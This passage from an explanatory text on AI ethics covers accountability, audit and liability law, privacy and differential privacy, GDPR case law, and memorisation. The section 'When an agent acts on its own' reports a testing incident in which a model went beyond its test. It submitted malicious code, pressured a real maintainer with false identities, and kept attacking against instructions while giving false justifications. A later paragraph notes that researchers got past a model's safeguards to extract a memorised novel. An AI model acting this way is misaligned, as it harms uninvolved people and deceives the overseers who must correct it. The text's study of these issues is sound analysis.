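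Her first barrier is the problem of many hands, a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson had used about government. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to find one whose contribution explains it. The recent immigrant with no credit record in her new country could be refused a loan in this way. The supplier trained its model on people with long records and said so on page 40 of the manual. The bank's data staff entered her missing history as a zero, as they did for every blank field. A manager set the cut-off without knowing about either choice, and a loan officer with two minutes for each file confirmed the refusal. Each of them could blame another. Mittelstadt observes the same problem in AI generally and concludes that responsibility has to be spread across the network of people who designed, trained and configured a system.

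The second barrier is the belief that bugs are inevitable, which makes even an error that ordinary testing would have caught seem like nobody's fault. The third is blaming the computer, as when the loan officer tells the applicant that "the system" turned her down. Nissenbaum's last barrier is that companies claim full ownership rights over their software but use their licences to disclaim liability for it.

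In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a problem that more care cannot remove. He assumed that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. A learning machine acquires some of its behaviour from experience after its makers have finished building it, and it may store what it learns in a form that nobody can read. In some cases, then, neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted or prevented what the machine did, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

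The usual reply is that people can close the gap by assigning duties in advance. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap opens depends on the arrangements people make as they develop a technology. The law often does this already. In many countries, owners must pay for damage their animals do, even if they could not have foreseen it, because they chose to keep the animals.

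The reply is strong for a bank. In the earlier loan example, the bank could not say which creditworthy people in group A its model would wrongly refuse, but it could estimate the number at about 100 in every 800. Someone who adopts a policy with a known error rate can fairly be held accountable for the errors. The reply does not show that anybody deserves blame for each error, so Matthias may still be right about moral responsibility, though a refused applicant probably cares less about blame than about getting her loan.

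Assigning duties can also go wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system that the operator barely controlled. If the bank made the loan officer with two minutes per file answerable for every refusal, it would have filled in the form and protected everyone else. The person who must answer needs the power to change things:

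> The head of lending answers to the board for every decision the model makes, including errors nobody predicted, and may switch the model off at any time. The supplier must answer the bank's questions about a suspected fault within ten working days or lose that quarter's fee. An applicant who disputes a refusal may have it reviewed by an employee who has the time and authority to grant the loan. If she is still dissatisfied, she may go to the ombudsman, whose decision the bank will follow.

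### New York's audit law

A city or country can't negotiate duties like these separately with thousands of organisations. New York City tried requiring audits instead. Under its Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test those tools every year for disparate impact by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tools.

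*Null Compliance* (2024) covers the first months, using a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up largely of companies that had recruited Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and job listings as if they were looking for work, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

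Nobody can tell how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Such an employer might not use a hiring tool of this kind, or might not have heard of the law. It might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have commissioned an audit and kept it secret, sent its notices by email, or put everything on a page that the students never reached. Some of these would be violations and others would not. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did.

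Much of the uncertainty comes from how the city's rules define the tools they cover. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could rank candidates with the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

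The published audits also probably make the tools on the market look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audit reports fell below the four-fifths threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, would fail that test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to hide a bad result. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result does not breach it, but publishing one could help somebody sue the employer for discrimination. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

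In Bovens's form, the employer has to provide information, but the forum is a job seeker who can't question the employer and whose main remedy is to apply somewhere else. According to *Null Compliance*, enforcement relied on complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and candidates who don't know that a tool has screened them are unlikely to complain.

Little had improved by early November 2024, when Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public audit reports, and audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, then examined how the city department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble spotting violations when employers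 did not disclose their use of AI, and it handled complaints inadequately. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* summarises the figures, with the department finding one problem among 32 companies and the state's auditors finding at least 17 possible ones among the same companies.

The 17 were only potential violations, but the difference suggests that silence is easier to interpret than the department's results implied, at least for an official who looks hard. The Comptroller's audit also illustrates the last row of the table, where the regulator has to answer. It had some effect, since DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised to do better.

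A bank regulator could avoid null compliance by requiring every bank to file each year either an audit of its loan model or a statement, signed by a director and giving reasons, that it uses no such model. A bank that filed neither would be in breach, and one that filed a false statement would face more serious consequences. Loan applicants would still need their own remedy, such as the rights of review in Colorado's AI law.

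### Who must prove what

Liability gives an injured person access to a forum with real power, the court, but it helps her only if she can prove her case. A person who sues for negligence usually has to show that the defendant was at fault, that she suffered damage, and that the fault caused the damage. Causation is very hard to prove with AI. The immigrant might discover that the supplier had tested its model badly and still be unable to show that better testing would have changed her score.

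The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to deal with this. A claimant would still have had to show that the defendant broke a duty of care and that the AI system's output harmed her. The court would then have presumed that the breach influenced the output if this was reasonably likely, and the defendant could have tried to prove otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it, and it did so later that year.

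The EU adopted a Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) that applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a law from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove fault.

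Several rules make that easier. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

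The directive does not help someone who has been refused a loan. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. According to its preamble, purely economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability. A customer might therefore have a claim against the manufacturer of a faulty banking app that wiped her family photographs, but not for a wrongful loan refusal that cost her a car and then a job.

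| Legal route | What the claimant must prove | Could it cover a refused loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Fault, damage and a causal link | In some countries |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Fault and damage from the output; the court could presume the link between them | Wherever national law did |
| Product Liability Directive | Defect, damage and a causal link, with presumptions to help | No |
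| EU equality law | Facts that suggest discrimination; the bank must then disprove it | Yes, for ethnic origin or sex |

Critics of the withdrawn directive argued that it would duplicate the AI Act and the new product rules. They had a point about physical injury, but the product rules do not change the burden of proof for lending, hiring and other decisions that mostly cause people to lose money or opportunities. Equality law shifts that burden, but only for people who can rely on a protected characteristic. The immigrant may have no such claim if the bank's mistake concerned her missing record and not her ethnic origin. She could still claim compensation under the GDPR if the bank had broken data protection rules, but she would have to prove the breach and the damage.

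### When an agent acts on its own

So far the AI system has produced a score or a decision, and the bank has carried it out. An agent can also send messages, open accounts and change files, and may do things nobody asked for. This happened in July 2026 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the British government's science department, while it was testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.

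The models were supposed to attack a simulated network, but according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

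This seems to be a case of Matthias's responsibility gap. Nobody told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour so severe. But many people's decisions contributed to it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, which was common practice in such tests. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic had trained a model that would act this way.

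One could ask the model to account for itself. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did something close to this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the situation in a simulation and gave the model up to 16 extra pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task with all 16 pieces, it continued the attack in every run they observed. It still did so in 3 of 25 runs after they also explicitly told it not to attack. It often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons did not support this.

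So the model's answers were a poor guide to its conduct, and it is hard to see how it could face consequences as a person or a company does. The organisations that built and ran it are the ones that have to answer.

AISI owed the first account, because it chose the conditions of the test and was the only party that could stop it. It owed that account above all to the maintainer and the other people the agents had targeted. It says it contacted the affected parties and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify users and remove what the agents had left behind. It also published its mistakes and conceded that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. But the people it notified had no obvious way to question it or impose consequences on it. That power lies with the government department AISI belongs to, and ultimately with Parliament.

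Experts differed somewhat on how harshly to judge the test. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said of this and similar incidents, "You just don't test without monitoring." In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", although he too had reservations about the monitoring. Nissenbaum had recommended in 1996 that the computing profession set a clear standard of care, and testers of AI agents evidently still needed one.

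Anthropic owed an account of the model's training and character. The company reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs. It described the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Explaining the conduct was harder. When Anthropic investigated biased reasoning by the same model in a separate incident, it could not find a single root cause in the training. A company can therefore report honestly what its product did and still be unable to explain why.

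Anthropic's forum is also weaker than it looks. AISI could question the company and publish its judgement, but CTech notes that AISI gets access to models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked the judgement could presumably stop cooperating. Having two separate investigations did help. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. A reader with only one of the reports might not have known that this was in doubt. Järviniemi and colleagues add that AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation group, for a separate review. METR can ask questions and pass judgement, but somebody else would have to impose any consequences.

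A bank that lets a lending agent email applicants and request their records from other companies would be in AISI's position, since the bank chooses what the agent can reach and whether anyone monitors it. If the agent used a false name to press an applicant's employer for her salary, the bank should answer to the applicant and the employer first, then settle the supplier's share of the cost. It should also decide before launch who can cut off the agent's access, and how quickly.

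## Specifying privacy: control, context and mathematical guarantees

A lending agent can gather far more about an applicant than a loan officer would have time to read. After the bank has decided who answers for the agent, it still has to decide which records the agent may use. Its staff could disagree even about customers' payment histories, the most ordinary data they hold.

### Three conceptions of privacy

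In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the American legal scholar Alan Westin defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Under this definition, the bank may use an applicant's payment history if she agrees. Consent forms apply the same idea and show its main weakness, because an applicant who needs a car to get to work will tick any box the loan requires. Her history also describes other people, such as the ex-husband who shared her account, and her consent gives him no control over what the bank learns about him.

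Helen Nissenbaum, who described the four barriers to accountability, proposed a different conception in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argued that people mostly do not object to sharing information as such. They object when it moves in ways that break the norms of the setting it came from. Describing a flow of information means filling in five parameters:

- the sender, such as the applicant's previous bank
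- the recipient, the bank she is applying to
- the subject, the applicant herself
- the type of information, here the dates and amounts of missed payments
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as "for assessing credit and nothing else"

If the same file goes to her employer instead, the flow of information breaks the norms of banking. Critics object that this ties privacy to custom, and customs can be bad or, for a new technology, may not exist. Nissenbaum answers that breaking with custom counts against a practice but doesn't condemn it, because people can still show that the practice serves the purposes of the setting better. To show this for banking, someone has to judge what lending is for.

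The third conception comes from computer science and limits what anyone can learn about one person from whatever an organisation releases. Applied to payment histories, the three give different verdicts:

| What the bank does | Control | Contextual integrity | Limit on learning about one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a missed payment to a credit agency without asking the customer | Violated | Respected, where lenders customarily do this | Violated |
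| Sends a customer's full history to her employer with her permission | Respected | Violated | Violated |
| Publishes default rates by district, with random noise added, without asking anyone | Violated | Probably respected | Respected |

No two conceptions agree on all three cases. The credit agency is the hardest case for the control conception. If customers could withhold their missed payments, those with the worst records would do so, and lenders would have to treat everyone with a blank file as a possible bad risk. Anyone who thinks consent is enough will have the most trouble with the employer case.

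### Differential privacy

The third conception has an exact definition, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published in 2006. A procedure M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D is a dataset, and D′ is the same dataset with one person's data changed. M is a procedure that produces a result from the data, and it must involve chance, for example by adding random noise. S is any set of possible results, such as "a default rate above 5%", and M(D) ∈ S means the result is in S. Pr is probability, which comes only from the chance in M. The constant e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is zero or a positive number that sets the strength of the guarantee. The inequality must hold for every S and every such pair of datasets, including when D and D′ are swapped.

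If ε is 0, one person's data make no difference to the result, and nobody can learn anything from the result. If ε is 0.1, changing one person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. This holds whatever else an attacker knows.

Randomised response, a survey method Stanley Warner devised in 1965, shows how this works. Suppose the bank wants to know how many of its borrowers have hidden a debt from it. Each borrower tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

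A borrower with a hidden debt says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A borrower without one says "yes" only when the first coin lands tails and the second lands heads, which has probability 1/4. The first probability is three times the second, and the ratio is reversed for "no". Therefore e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

The bank learns little about any one borrower. If it thought there was a 10% chance that she had a hidden debt, a "yes" would raise that chance to 25%. The bank can still estimate how common hidden debts are across the group. If a share p of borrowers have hidden debts, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 300 "yes" answers from 1,000 borrowers suggest that p is about 10%. The coins make this estimate uncertain by five or six percentage points either way. With 100,000 borrowers, the uncertainty would be about half a point.

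The protection weakens with each use. If the bank asked the same question ten times, with new coins each time, the limits would add up to ε = 11, and a borrower who said "yes" every time would almost certainly have a hidden debt. An organisation therefore has to set a total limit, usually called a privacy budget, for everything it releases about the same people.

Differential privacy also permits inferences that some people would call intrusive. Suppose the bank finds, from noisy statistics, that customers who start paying for groceries by credit card usually miss a loan payment within six months. It can then predict a missed payment for a woman who starts doing this, even if her records were not in the study. She may feel that the bank has found out something private, but differential privacy limits only what her own data add to the results. Its defenders accept this because a rule against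 learning general facts would forbid statistics altogether.

### The 2020 Census

The inequality does not specify how large ε should be or whose data count as one unit. Dwork called the choice of ε "a social question".

The US Census Bureau must by law keep individual answers confidential, and it had protected earlier censuses partly by swapping some households' records between areas. Its researchers later tested whether they could identify people from the 2010 results. They reconstructed a record for every resident from the published tables, matched these records to commercial data, and confirmed the identity of about 52 million people, 17% of the population. The historian Steven Ruggles and others replied that guessing would have produced many of the matches. The Bureau still used differential privacy for the 2020 results.

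In April 2021 the Census Bureau released trial data with a total ε of 12.2. Many users wanted more accurate figures, and in June the Bureau settled on 19.61 for the tables that states use to draw electoral districts, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for housing. With ε at 17.14, one person's answers could in principle make a result 28 million times as likely, so the formal guarantee is very weak by itself. The actual protection is probably much better, because the figure is a worst case across all the tables combined and each count received only a small part of the privacy budget. But the Bureau cannot derive that better protection from the total ε, and has to support it with experiments like the one Ruggles disputed.

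The Bureau also chose to publish state populations without noise because they determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. In its tables about people, it applied the privacy guarantee to each person, so a family of five has a weaker guarantee for facts that all its members share.

The bank would face the same choice of unit. Suppose it promises ε = 0.1 for each monthly payment. A customer makes 36 payments in three years, so the limit for her whole history is 3.6, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 37 instead of by 11%. Both descriptions are true, and the bank would probably advertise the first. A smaller ε also requires more noise, which can hide unfair treatment of a small group.

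### When data are personal

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to "personal data", meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It imposes almost no obligations on a company whose data are not personal. Much therefore depends on whether the term covers pseudonymised data, in which an organisation has replaced names with codes and keeps the key separately.

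The EU's Court of Justice considered such data in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, transferred the shares of Banco Popular Español to a buyer. It later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each labelled with a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could connect to a name. Five complaints followed, because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, decided that the SRB had broken its duty to inform the people concerned, but a lower court annulled that decision.

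The judges held that the comments related to their authors, because an opinion expresses its holder's thinking. They also held that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", so the comments might not be personal for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in another way, such as by cross-checking. But the SRB still had to name Deloitte when it collected the comments. That duty depends on whether the SRB could identify the authors at the time, according to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025). The judges set aside the lower court's ruling and sent the case back.

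The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but the Court reads its definitions as it reads the GDPR's. So if the bank sends coded payment histories to its model supplier, the records are personal data for the bank but may not be for the supplier. If the supplier could pass them to a marketing firm able to match them to names, they are personal data for that transfer and for the firm's later use.

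Readers of the judgment disagreed about how much it had changed. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a note in a law journal, says it explicitly confirmed a "relative" approach, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. *When data relate to us*, by the digital rights network EDRi, says the ruling "reaffirms, not narrows" earlier law, and that pseudonymised data are still personal because someone could re-identify them. EDRi is right that earlier cases had pointed the same way, but its claim about pseudonymised data goes too far. The judges rejected the argument that the mere existence of a key makes the data personal for everyone.

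### The proposal to change the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative test for personal data to the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under this test, information would not be personal data for an organisation without means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person. The Commission also wanted power to help specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal. Another article would confirm that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that does not require consent.

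Supporters argue that the change would make the law clearer and cheaper to follow. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that the whole package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) said the Commission was "effectively codifying" the SRB judgment, which would give some businesses stronger grounds for arguing that the GDPR does not apply to their data. The judgment itself contains what may be the best argument for a relative test, which is that a company cannot fulfil some duties, such as telling a person how her data is used, if it has no way of finding out who she is.

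In a 2026 joint statement, the heads of the EDPB (the board of national data protection authorities) and the EDPS urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition. The EDPS said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" and was out of line with the Court's case law. The definition did depart from the case law on one point. Under it, data would not become personal for a company merely because a later recipient could identify people, whereas the Court had held that passing data to such a recipient can make them personal for the sender too. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the two regulators also objected that personal data should be defined by what they are, not by what they are not.

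The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, dropped the new definition early in 2026. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council was giving regulators more power to interpret the law, even though he thought their strict readings had made reform necessary. For example, a new Article 29a in a Council working paper would ask the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people.

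The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It kept the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but also kept the idea of an article on AI, now numbered 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that AI developers already often rely on legitimate interest for training, and that the article would settle a legal dispute in their favour.

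Critics now focus on this article. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Max Schrems, the privacy group's founder, calls it "nothing but a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that companies could use decades of messages and posts, including those of people who were never their customers, and that the safeguards the Council mentions, such as a right to object, already apply. Its claim that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail is less certain. Legitimate interest normally requires a company to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the existing article on legitimate interest would remain the legal basis. Judges would probably have to decide how much of that weighing would still be required.

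None of this is law yet, although the part of the package that amends the AI Act is. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. The definition of personal data has kept almost the same wording since a 1995 directive, and may well keep it again. Its scope has meanwhile depended on court rulings and on what it takes to identify somebody.

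### Memorisation and inference

Language models have made it easier to identify anonymous people from what they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used models to match anonymous accounts to named ones based on the content of their posts. In tests that included linking accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles, they found up to 68% of the true matches, with 90% of the proposed matches correct. The best older method found almost none. The forum users had once linked the two accounts themselves, so they may have been easier to find than people who were trying to hide. But the comments that Deloitte received were also free text expressing opinions, and a company that could not reasonably have identified who wrote them in 2019 might be able to now. Under the Court's test, the same file could then become personal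 data even if its contents had not changed.

Models can also infer facts that people never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (2024), by Staab and colleagues, had GPT-4 read the comments of 520 Reddit users and guess details such as where they lived, their income and their sex. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. Human readers supplied the answers counted as correct, so this figure measures how often the model agreed with careful people. Using the model cost a small fraction of what human readers would.

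Memorisation is a separate problem, in which a model repeats text from its training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues estimated that one model with six billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models memorised more, and models were more likely to repeat text that appeared many times in the data. Ahmed and colleagues showed in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) that memorisation also affects commercial products. After getting around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. Because many copies of a famous novel appear online, these figures are weak evidence of how often a model would repeat a bank statement that appeared once in its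 training data. They do show that a model can still contain text that its safeguards stop it from repeating.

Suppose the bank trains its chat assistant on customers' emails. If the assistant repeats one customer's account of her divorce to another customer, it violates privacy under all three conceptions. They differ when the assistant instead guesses from her spending that she is getting divorced. Control gives her little protection unless it covers conclusions as well as data, because the assistant inferred a fact she never disclosed and had no chance to withhold. The guess can violate contextual integrity, since information about her marriage has reached a lender. It does not violate differential privacy if the assistant learned the pattern from other people.

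Differential privacy limits memorisation but reduces performance. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with a guarantee of ε = 2 and a tiny allowed probability of failure. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee applied to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. Protection would be much weaker than ε = 2 for a customer who wrote 40 emails about her divorce, or for one whose sister and solicitor had also written about it.

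### Can anyone check that a model has forgotten?

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data deleted. The bank can delete a row from a database and check that it is gone. A trained model has no such row, because training on each record slightly changed many of the model's parameters.

The dependable method is to retrain the model without the record. This may take minutes for a loan model with a few dozen inputs, but it can take months for a large language model, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into parts and training a separate small model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. This removes the record's influence completely, but developers have to plan the split before training, and it can make the combined model less accurate.

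Other methods adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material, and these are much harder to trust. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested several of them. After the adjustment, models that were meant to stay useful for other tasks retained on average 21% of what they should have forgotten. Storing the parameters with less precision, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%, which suggests the adjustment had mostly hidden the information instead of removing it.

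A test can therefore prove that deletion failed if the model produces the record, but if it doesn't, a different prompt might still elicit the record. Inspecting the parameters does not settle the matter either. Thudi and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that training with a record and training without it can lead to practically the same parameters. Others have disputed how closely the two can match, but the paper's practical advice to verify how a model was trained, rather than test the finished model, still holds.

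For payment histories, the bank could write:

> The bank may use three years of payment history only to decide on loans and to test its loan model. Before it collects the records, it must name every company that will receive them, even in coded form. The statistics it publishes in a year must together satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1 for each customer. Every three months it must retrain the model without the records it has deleted, and keep the remaining data and settings until the next retraining so the regulator can repeat the process.

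The rule's limits on how data is used and who receives it come from contextual integrity, and the rule does not require consent for the ordinary use of a payment history in lending. A customer who thinks of privacy as control will find that too little protection. The bank can make the promise in the rule's final sentence only if it trains the loan model itself. It could not make the same promise about a chat assistant built on another company's model, because it has neither the training data nor the means to repeat the training.

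## Deciding what to do when the principles conflict

The bank now has a rule for each of the four principles, and two of the rules are hard to follow together. The fairness rule requires the risk team to compare wrongful refusals between groups and publish what it finds about large gaps. The privacy rule limits how much a year's published statistics can reveal about any one customer. For a small ethnic group, a figure imprecise enough to satisfy the privacy rule may be too imprecise to show whether the bank treats the group fairly.

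*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) argues that AI ethics should move on from listing principles to examining the conflicts between them. One of its examples comes from a British House of Lords committee, which declared that no AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life is acceptable unless it can fully explain its decisions. Some systems diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors but may not be able to explain their decisions fully. The committee's principle makes no exception for them, so a hospital that followed it might have to give some patients worse diagnoses.

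Whittlestone and colleagues call such a conflict a tension, meaning that people seem to have to give up one value to achieve another. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI*, a longer report by several of the same researchers, distinguishes three kinds of tension. In a true dilemma, the values exclude each other, as when Antigone could not both bury her brother and obey the king. In a dilemma in practice, people could have both values if they had better technology, more time or more money. In a false dilemma, they could already have both but have not looked hard enough, as when a company announces that privacy must be sacrificed but has not studied the alternatives.

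The conflicts in the loan example can be sorted like this:

| Conflict | Kind | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and equal error rates | True, when base rates differ | Choosing a criterion for each use |
| Auditing a small group and protecting its members | False for the bank's own staff, practical for the public | Restricted access, more applicants |
| Private training and accuracy for small groups | Practical | More data, better training methods |
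| Explaining decisions and protecting training data | Practical | Explanations built from the applicant's own data |
| Explaining decisions and keeping trade secrets | Mostly false | Showing the formula to a regulator |
| Keeping logs and deleting data | True, while someone may need the log | A time limit |

Whether a conflict is a practical dilemma or a false one depends partly on how long people can wait. A hospital might reasonably postpone a new system until researchers have made it easier to explain. A bank that already uses its loan model can't postpone the audit in the same way, because it may be unfairly denying loans to some applicants in the meantime.

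### A private audit of 80 people

Suppose that in one quarter 80 creditworthy people from a small ethnic group, group C, apply for loans, and the bank refuses 10 of them (12.5%). Publishing the exact number of refusals can reveal whether a particular person was refused. If the bank later corrects one woman's recorded ethnic origin to group C and changes the published count to 11, anyone who knows about the correction learns that the bank refused her.

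Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a published result, prevents this by adding random noise to the count. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) describes the standard method, which draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise has a scale of 1/ε and a standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, of √2/ε.

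The bank's privacy rule allows a total ε of 1 for everything it publishes in a year. If the bank divides this equally among ten statistics, the count for group C gets ε = 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 14.1 people. Out of 80 people, that is about 18 percentage points, which is more than the rate the bank is trying to measure. The published count would be below zero about 18% of the time.

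The table shows what happens with a larger ε or more applicants. It treats the number of creditworthy applicants as public and compares the noise with sampling error, the chance variation from having so few people. The last column assumes that the rate in the rest of the population is also exactly 12.5%, so any gap comes from the noise.

| ε | Creditworthy applicants | Noise (standard deviation) | Sampling error | Chance that noise alone shows a gap above five points |
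|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 17.7 points | 3.7 points | 67% |
| 1 | 80 | 1.8 points | 3.7 points | 2% |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1.8 points | 1.2 points | 2% |

With ε = 0.1 and 80 applicants, two audits in three would report a gap that does not exist. With ε = 1, the noise added for privacy matters less than the small size of the group, which would be a problem even without the noise.

The bank could therefore raise ε for this count, but an ε of 1 uses up the whole year's allowance, so it would have to publish nothing else or break its promise to customers. It could instead wait for more applicants. Ten times as many people would reduce the noise in percentage points to a tenth of its size, and sampling error to about a third. But at 80 applicants a quarter, the bank would need two and a half years to reach 800, and the model could be treating group C unfairly all that time. Several banks could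 reach 800 sooner by pooling their figures, but the result would not show which of them was at fault.

The best remedy is to ask who needs the exact number. Noise protects applicants from people who read the published statistics. The risk team already holds the applicants' files, so it can use exact counts to detect unfairness without publishing anything or learning anything new about them. Watson concludes that, without a larger sample, improving privacy, fairness or usefulness means losing some of another, which is a reasonable description only of what the bank can publish. If the bank keeps its check internal, however, outsiders have to take its word for the result.

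### Private training and small groups

Noise can also make a model itself less fair. To train a neural network with differential privacy, developers usually limit how much each example can change the model and then add noise to the changes. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that this training method reduces accuracy most for small groups. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits, but cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. After ordinary training, the network recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. After private training, with ε at about 6, it still recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s.

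A network learns common examples quickly, and after that they change it little. Rare examples would change it more, so the limit reduces their effect more, and the noise easily obscures the few that appear in each round of training. The limit alone reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from combining it with noise.

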